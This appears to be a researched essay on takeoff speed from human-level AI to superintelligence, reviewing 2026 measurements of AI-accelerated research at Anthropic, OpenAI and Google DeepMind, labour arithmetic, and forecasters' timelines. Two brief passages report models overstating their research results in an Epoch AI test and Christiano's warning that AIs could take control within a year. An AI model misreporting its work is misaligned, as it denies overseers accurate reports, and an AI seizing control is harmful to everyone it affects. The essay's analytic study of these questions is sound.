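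AI could surpass people by thinking faster, working in larger numbers, or thinking better. The first two need no new design once human-level AI exists, because a company can run the same model on faster chips or run many copies on the chips used to train it.

A mind could run much faster than a human brain does. Nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Even so, he doesn't consider sped-up humans to be superintelligences.

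Most of the digital advantages that Genewein and colleagues list also concern speed and numbers. AIs can read several books in seconds, compute faster on better hardware, move between machines, copy themselves with all their memories, and share what they learn directly. Only one item on the list, a larger working memory, clearly makes an individual AI a better thinker. Sotala warns that even enlarging working memory may require new software, because human working memory seems to depend partly on how well people ignore irrelevant information.

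Speed and numbers might be enough to meet the definition of superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues use. If a project would take 30,000 experts ten years, 30,000 AIs doing work of the same quality ten times as fast would finish it in one year. OpenAI could already run far more than that, if Chan and colleagues' estimate of about 20 million AI researchers is even roughly right. For work that needs only thought and is easy to divide, a human-level AI with expert skills could therefore become superintelligent as soon as its owner had enough chips.

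Three things could prevent this elsewhere. First, a million AIs of median human ability might not replace one outstanding scientist. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat "the World", a large group of people who voted on their moves. The result shows that having more people can't always make up for lower ability, although the group might have done better with a less crude way of cooperating than voting.

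Physical experiments are another obstacle. If a ten-year project includes two years of experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast AIs can finish it at most five times as fast as people, which is short of the tenfold speed-up in the definition. To do better, they would have to choose more informative experiments or manage without some of them, which requires better thinking.

Some ideas may be beyond human-level minds, however long they have to think. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* imagines a "General Intelligence Theorem", under which a mind at the human level can understand anything that can be understood. If that were true, enough time could make up for lower-quality thinking. Yudkowsky doubts it. He gives the example of an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra but follows instructions on an endless paper tape to simulate someone who can. The simulation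 would solve linear algebra problems that the person running it still didn't understand.

Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental reason for AI to stop near the human level. Their theoretical upper limit is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power. But with the simplest methods, even linear gains in intelligence would require very rapid growth in computation.

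Better methods can greatly reduce the computation each further gain requires. If a game-playing program considers 30 possible moves at every turn, looking one turn further ahead takes 30 times as much computation, so 1,000 times as much lets it look only two turns further. If the program learns to consider only the three most promising moves, the same increase lets it look six turns further. According to Genewein and colleagues, progress in chess and most other difficult problems has come from more efficient search like this rather than from brute force. Whether each gain above the human level takes more computation than the last therefore depends on how long human or AI researchers can keep finding such shortcuts.

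## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and check results, and in 2026 several of them measured how much it helps. An independent group also examined one company from the inside. These measurements all cover AI that still works alongside people, but they are the closest available evidence of how strong the feedback loop is.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

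The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

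METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only one way of analysing the data, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

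When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which could exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at the public models could see a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and still found that scores rose about 1.6 times as fast afterwards as before. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR took the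 unreleased models' scores from Anthropic's records and did not test those models itself.

The greatest weakness is that outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, the two things that matter most for predicting what happens next. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

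The redactions also make it hard to tell how old the speed-up is. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. Brinsa reports that in the private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

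METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, and AI's share of the speed-up is 80% on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also interpreted METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), and moved their forecasts earlier because of it.

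METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor.

Anthropic's recent acceleration may come from reasoning training rather than coding agents. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, which Epoch AI links to the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, that this change happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept to their old trend until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled too. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because they weren't yet good enough.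 Anthropic may have got the same one-time gain from reasoning training later, which would help explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other developers.

A new training method would make the line steeper once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep making it steeper. One year of scores is too little to tell these explanations apart. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. That would fit a line that keeps getting steeper, but dprkay accepts that the pattern could be noise.

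Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

### Why doubling progress could take ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a twofold speed-up means the researchers themselves must be working about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps.

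Better algorithms supply only part of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms must then improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use lead to a similar result. Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the yearly factor, so effective compute would have to grow about 127-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold. If physical compute still grew 3.75-fold a year, algorithms would have to improve about 34-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 3.2 times the pace on a logarithmic scale.

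Cotra then accounts for the compute that experiments need. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Because the human workforce grows no faster than before, AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary gain from AI would be about tenfold after several months at that pace, but says that much more or much less is plausible.

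The tenfold figure refers to how fast researchers work, not how many there are. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. A laboratory that hired ten times as many people would gain less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar measure, in which a fourfold gain means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood Research, writing when Mythos was new, considered a gain that large very unlikely.

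Cotra's answer is sensitive to its inputs. The table gives the labour needed before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, assuming that algorithms normally supply half of all progress.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Labour is a third of research effort | Labour is half | Labour is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 5.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.7 times | 14 times | 5.8 times | 3.7 times |
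| 2 times | 27 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| 3 times | 125 times | 25 times | 11 times |

Cotra starts from a doubling caused entirely by AI, which gives 9 in the middle column. That figure falls to 5.8 if AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses. With the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers, it is 3.2 even if AI causes all of the acceleration.

The square-root rule is also an assumption, because it sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1. With an elasticity of 0.71, making algorithms improve three times as fast takes about 23 times the labour. With 2.58, the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, it takes about six times. If researchers and experiments were perfect complements, no amount of labour would be enough, so a real speed-up due to AI is evidence against that extreme case.

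The allowance for ideas becoming harder to find may be too small. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year and have improved at twice that pace for six months. They are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. With an r of 1 and no duplicated effort, staying at that pace takes 1.7 times the research effort and so three times the labour, which raises the required gain from fourfold to 12-fold. At three times the normal pace, the required gain would rise from ninefold to 81-fold. Nobody reports a gain close to that. If algorithms have improved so fast for half a year, either AI accounts for less of the speedup or some other assumption is wrong. For example, ideas may have become harder to find more slowly than in the past, or experiments may limit researchers less than Cotra assumes.

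The calculation also treats AECI as a measure of effective compute. If Anthropic has got better at the kinds of task in the benchmarks but hasn't improved as much at others, less labour would be needed.

### What researchers report about themselves

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with Anthropic's employees, who informally put their own gain at about 12-fold. This is weak support, because people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR (2026) survey about AI tools, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even those figures. Also in May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

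A controlled trial would be better evidence, but such trials have become hard to run. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that many developers refused to join the follow-up because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. The trial therefore probably lost the people whom AI helped most. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

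Counting code is a way to measure the speedup without relying on opinions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since AI writes much of the code and more code isn't necessarily better. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise would still make researchers more than twice as productive if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's modelling.

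### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

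These success rates give a rough estimate of how much faster a researcher could work. Suppose a researcher hands every such task to an agent, spends a tenth of the usual time on instructions and checking, and redoes the failures by hand. At a 46% success rate, the work takes 64% of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.6 times as fast. At March's rate, the researcher would have been only 1.15 times as fast. The figure is more than 3 times for checking training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and about 1.2 times for the code that runs models. Researchers who run many agents at once could gain more, but the tasks that agents handle badly would take up a growing share of their day.

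OpenAI gave a more dramatic figure in September, when it said that its agents did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. At face value, people and agents together did four times as much work as the people alone. OpenAI also announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it expected overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities and judged the results.

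In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

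Seven weeks later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The interview included no new measurement, so the October figures are stronger evidence. They also show that a company can let AI write most of its code without clearly speeding up its progress. The difference from Anthropic may be partly real, since the companies use AI differently, and partly a result of how each built its index.

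### Can AI do the research itself?

Company-wide figures mix the work of AI with the work of people. Some researchers have therefore tested AI on research problems directly.

Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of their ability to invent one.

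*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a similar weakness. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original questions rejected both results.

AI does much better at choosing experiments when someone else has set the goal. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models and experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did all the programming, so coding skill could not decide the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they passed the best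 human attempts about four months before Opus 5.5 was tested.

This result would lower the amount of labour needed in Cotra's calculation. If AI gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, a laboratory in effect has 2.3 times the experiment compute, and it needs about four times the labour, instead of nine, to make algorithms improve three times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the skill doesn't carry over to experiments near the size of the largest training runs, where mistakes cost the most and researchers get few attempts.

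The tests suggest that AI is already excellent at searching for improvements to a problem that people have defined, but much less reliable at finding a new method or producing research that specialists accept. Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. tested only a few problems, and the models have improved since. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty et al. at METR reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

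### From assisted research to full automation

If AI research speeds up before human-level AI, human-level AI arrives sooner. The step from there to superintelligence may also be shorter, depending on what caused the speed-up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable.

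METR's results change Davidson's view of the first link most. Research labour seems to have grown much more than Davidson expected from about two years' worth of progress on the index, so each gain in AI's ability appears to add more labour than he had assumed.

We can learn less from the results about whether computing power will limit that labour. They are evidence against the view that extra researchers hardly help unless computing grows faster too. But they can't rule out the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing caps progress at several times today's pace, because a laboratory at twice its old pace could still be well below that cap. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

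Anthropic's training runs also grew throughout the period. If the best new algorithms help only at larger scales, some of the acceleration would disappear on fixed hardware, even with the same researchers and AI.

If factors other than AI caused much of the acceleration in AI progress, AI's labour contributed less to it, but progress may have become easier to make. Davidson therefore thinks that people who doubt AI's role should raise their estimate of how much progress each unit of effort brings, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster. Davidson concludes that progress has become more likely to accelerate after full automation, but "could still go either way".

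The measured gains may also not extend to everything a superintelligence must do. AECI combines tests with clear answers, and Epoch AI warned that the 2024 acceleration may have been smaller on tasks that are harder to check. Anthropic could therefore be doubling its pace in programming and mathematics while AI's judgment in biology or business improves at about the same rate as before.

An early speed-up also makes the arrival of full automation less abrupt, because more of the acceleration happens before human-level AI. Suppose fully automated research supplies 1,000 times the labour of unaided people, and the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress then becomes about 32 times as fast as it was without AI. If AI has already multiplied labour tenfold, research is already about three times as fast, and full automation makes it only another ten times faster.

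## How long do forecasters expect the step to take?

Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask only when human-level AI will arrive. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom also asked four groups, in 2012 and 2013, how long superintelligence would take after that. Respondents had to assume that a machine would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then gave the probability that machines would greatly outperform every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty years. The median answer was 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

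A constant chance of about 5% a year roughly fits both answers. It gives a 10% chance after two years, 50% after about 14, and 79% after thirty. This is a rough reading, because the two median answers may come from different people.

| Group | Replies | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
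| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

The overall result is weighted towards the views of people already committed to building AGI, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The most-cited authors gave only a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years. The question also covers less than the full step, because it starts from the performance of a typical member of a profession and ends at "most professions", which is easier to reach than virtually all cognitive tasks.

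In a much smaller survey from March 2024, which Kokotajlo and Lifland used in their forecast, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. That is 900 times the labour, yet their estimates ranged from only 1.5 to 20 times faster, with a typical answer of about five.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AIs developing better AIs at a growing pace until the process no longer needs people.

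Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. In 11 interviews, people mentioned limited computing power, and in five they mentioned data. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

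Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new concepts. Participants explained this split partly by saying that company researchers had watched earlier objections to AI fail one after another, but also that people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which benefit from bold claims. Academics said that colleagues might think them cranks for raising the subject. Field and colleagues did not use a random sample, and they don't estimate how many years the step would take.

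### How 95 years of work becomes a few months

Forecasters have mostly built models to estimate how many years it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. They judged that the last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to ASI, would be by far the hardest and would take humans 95 years without AI's help. But they expected AI to be making research 250 times as fast when that step began, compared with 25 times at the start of the previous step.

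| Estimate for the last step | People alone | At 250 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% range | 2.4 years | 3.5 days |
| Median | 95 years | 4.6 months |
| High end of the 80% range | 1,000,000 years | 4,000 years |

The same division gives nine months for the previous step (19 years / 25 = 0.76 years). The last step is five times as hard, but the pace is ten times as fast, so it takes half as long.

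The pace would also keep rising during the step, to 2,000 times by the end. If it rises by a constant percentage with each year's worth of work, the 95 years of work would take about two months. That matches the median of 0.16 years in the forecasters' simulation. Their median dates for the two milestones are further apart, at five months, because a delay in any earlier step also delays superintelligence, and the ranges allow for much larger delays than time savings.

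The 95 years come from a series of guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI would match a leading company's median researcher after ten years' worth of human research, and its best researcher after another five, which increases the total by half. They defined the next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, as twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in their forecast.

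They counted the last step as about one and a half times the size of that one. Most of it covered pulling further ahead of the field's best AI researchers, and the rest covered becoming superintelligent at everything else. Continuing the arithmetic gives 80 years. Their simulation, which draws each guess from a range, gives 95.

The length of the last step depends heavily on the first gap, from the median researcher to the best, which the forecasters put at one to 25 years. If that gap is one year instead of five, the last step takes about four years of human work, or six days at 250 times the human pace. If it is 25 years, the last step takes about 18,000 years of human work, or 72 years at the same pace.

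The multipliers are just as uncertain. For a SAR, one method gave a speed-up of 417, which the forecasters rejected because it felt too high. Two methods based on small surveys gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. To get from 25 to 250, they asked eight current or former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster work would go if everyone were as good as the company's best. For choosing and interpreting experiments, the answer was 3.25 times faster. The forecasters squared this number because the step was twice as large, and got about ten. If the answer had been two times, the multiplier would have been 100, and the last step would have taken 11 months at that pace instead of 4.6.

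Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also answered questions about the earlier steps. Three of them gave a median of one year for the step from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher, compared with less than four months in the simulation.

The model's basic idea is sound, since a harder step can take less time if the pace rises faster than the difficulty. The figures are much weaker, and the easiest guess to doubt is the short time allowed for AI to become superintelligent outside AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an AI that was extremely good at research to carry most of its skills over to other fields, but the AIs of 2026 are still far better at mathematics than at office work.

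### A model with slower takeoffs

The group's next attempt, the AI Futures Model of December 2025, replaced the separate guesses for each step with a continuous simulation. It first extends the trend in METR's time horizon to predict when an automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's programming, will arrive. It then tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI's taste matches the best human researcher's, people are no longer needed, and the simulation continues with AI alone.

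The next stage depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up takes about 70% as long as the previous one. In the median run of the new model, with only taste improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Going from 25 times the human pace to 2,000 times takes a little over six doublings. If the first takes a month, six doublings take about three months at the *AI 2027* ratio and about ten months at the new model's ratio.

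The AI Futures Project slowed this part down after checking how quickly AIs had moved through the human range on various measures. The doublings still got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* forecast. In the new model, a company's computing power can also grow, which makes very long takeoffs less likely.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to ASI within a year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which might matter within a year or so, and partly because a company with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo thought the model was the best available but trusted it less for how long takeoff lasts than for when it starts.

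The new model put the superhuman coder in about 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old one, mainly because AI speeds up research less in the new model before it can do all the coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and that an automated coder would have to handle tasks that take a person one year instead of three. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

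In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had become less happy with time horizons as a guide, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any length does. They added two methods, one that extends the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers and one that extends the trend in AI companies' revenue.

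### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic suggested that progress was faster than forecast in August. The AI Futures Project used the report to calculate that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which predicted the fastest progress in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. By this estimate, AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

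In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November, everyone in the group expected one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues supported the new forecast with several methods.

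| Method | Predicted date of the first SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that researchers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Use only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

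The last method gives the earliest date because it keeps only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress at least as much as METR's report implied. Fewer than 4% of runs met this condition. In most of them AI's research taste was already high, and in the median run it matched that of an ordinary researcher at a leading company. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because those runs had been growing more slowly than runs that reach 1.7 usually do.

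A model that assigned only a 4% probability to what happened may contain an error, and the few runs that match the data could match for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several rely on the same measurements from inside Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times, which would move most of the dates later again.

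The revision mainly moves the start of the step earlier. It also suggests that getting from a SAR to an AI that matches top experts at everything would be quick, because the group gives at least a 35% chance that both will arrive by the end of 2027. But superintelligence has to beat those experts by a wide margin, so this isn't a forecast for the whole step.

### Forecasts of different events

The forecasts are hard to compare because people use "superintelligence" for different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses the word for both a SAR and an AI that can do all digital work. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who once argued for a slow takeoff, now warns that AIs could take control within 6 to 12 months. His forecast is about AIs gaining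 power, which might happen before they surpass people at nearly everything.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three claims that people often make together: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically soon after. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a person can agree about where AI is heading without expecting it to get there soon.

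Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mostly discuss the third claim. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this slower change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. That could be true even if a laboratory built a superintelligence within months of human-level AI, so their position doesn't directly conflict with a forecast of a fast takeoff.

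Some researchers give dates for both ends of the step. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion with three of them, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). 张 reports in a Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted AI would surpass top human experts at all work done on a computer in three to four years. 张 also reports that the participants expected AI that can do any office job in one to two years and superintelligence in three to five. Those two ranges leave between one and four years for the step.

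They also suggested why there might still be no intelligence explosion by 2036. Schulman pointed out that each new model seems astonishing at first but dull after some use, because it lacks judgment. He thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. Beren Millidge imagined AIs that excel at every benchmark but never quite cope with the real world. Charlie O'Neill suspected that further progress would require a fundamentally new method, which current AIs might not be able to invent.

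Patel has since become more confident of a fast step. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought they could arrive as early as 2027.

The table compares forecasts of how long the step will take rather than when it will happen. Two of the times are not stated directly, only implied by other figures. The row for Davidson comes from the 2023 Open Philanthropy report.

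| Forecast | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Typical worker in most professions | Far above everyone in most professions | about 14 years (implied) |
| Davidson | Human professional at practically all tasks | Far above professionals at those tasks | less than a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | ASI | about a year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | ASI | 60% chance within three years |
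| Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill | Any office job | Above top experts | one to four years (implied) |
| Patel | Best human AI researcher | Best experts in every field | about a year |

No two rows cover the same interval. Patel's ends when an AI has only matched the best experts, and the forecasts that start from an AI coder include some progress towards human-level AI. Still, the recent forecasts are much shorter than the expectations of 2012 and 2013. Part of the change must come from who is forecasting, since the recent forecasters are a few people who study fast AI progress closely, but they also have evidence that nobody had then.

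### Why they disagree

Even forecasters who expect a fast takeoff disagree about r, the returns to research effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median guesses imply an r of about 4. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months and researchers don't duplicate work, a 1,024-fold gain takes about ten months if r is 4 and 25 months if r is 1.2.

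The difference comes mainly from what they count as progress. Davidson measured how much less computation new methods need to match old AIs, then doubled r to allow for abilities the old methods lacked. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought doubling r was not enough. They considered how much computation old methods would need to match new AIs, which could be unlimited. For example, they argued that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best program. Their point about the limits of old methods is fair, but it doesn't show how often researchers will find better ones, and nobody has measured r by their method.

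Davidson's older model also shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their inputs. It breaks research and the wider economy into tasks and estimates how much effective compute AI needs to do a given share of them. In 2023 it predicted AGI around 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model for the faster growth in computing and algorithms since then moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

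People also disagree about whether an AI that is excellent at AI research would soon be excellent at everything else. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the about six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at basically everything, so another leap of that size could produce an AI as general as a person.

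Cindy Wu, another critic, objected that the hard part of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can't cheat, which takes suitable data and practice tasks. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. He added that learning methods tend to be general. The transformer, developed for translation, also turned out to be good at generating images. Developers first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the models later became useful in many other fields.

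The examples support Patel's claim about learning methods better than his claim about measures. Predicting human text rewards a model for knowing what people would write, even where they are wrong, and a model can learn games quickly without being able to run a company. Patel also argues that better data has come mostly from filtering text and generating more of it, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. His evidence covers the first stage of training, but an AI learning medicine or management may need practice tasks that only experts in those fields can design.

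Ege Erdil, an economist of AI progress who worked on several of the efficiency estimates, is more cautious. In a debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Both said the difference was not huge. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that is a different event from an intelligence explosion, so it doesn't conflict with the 20% estimate.

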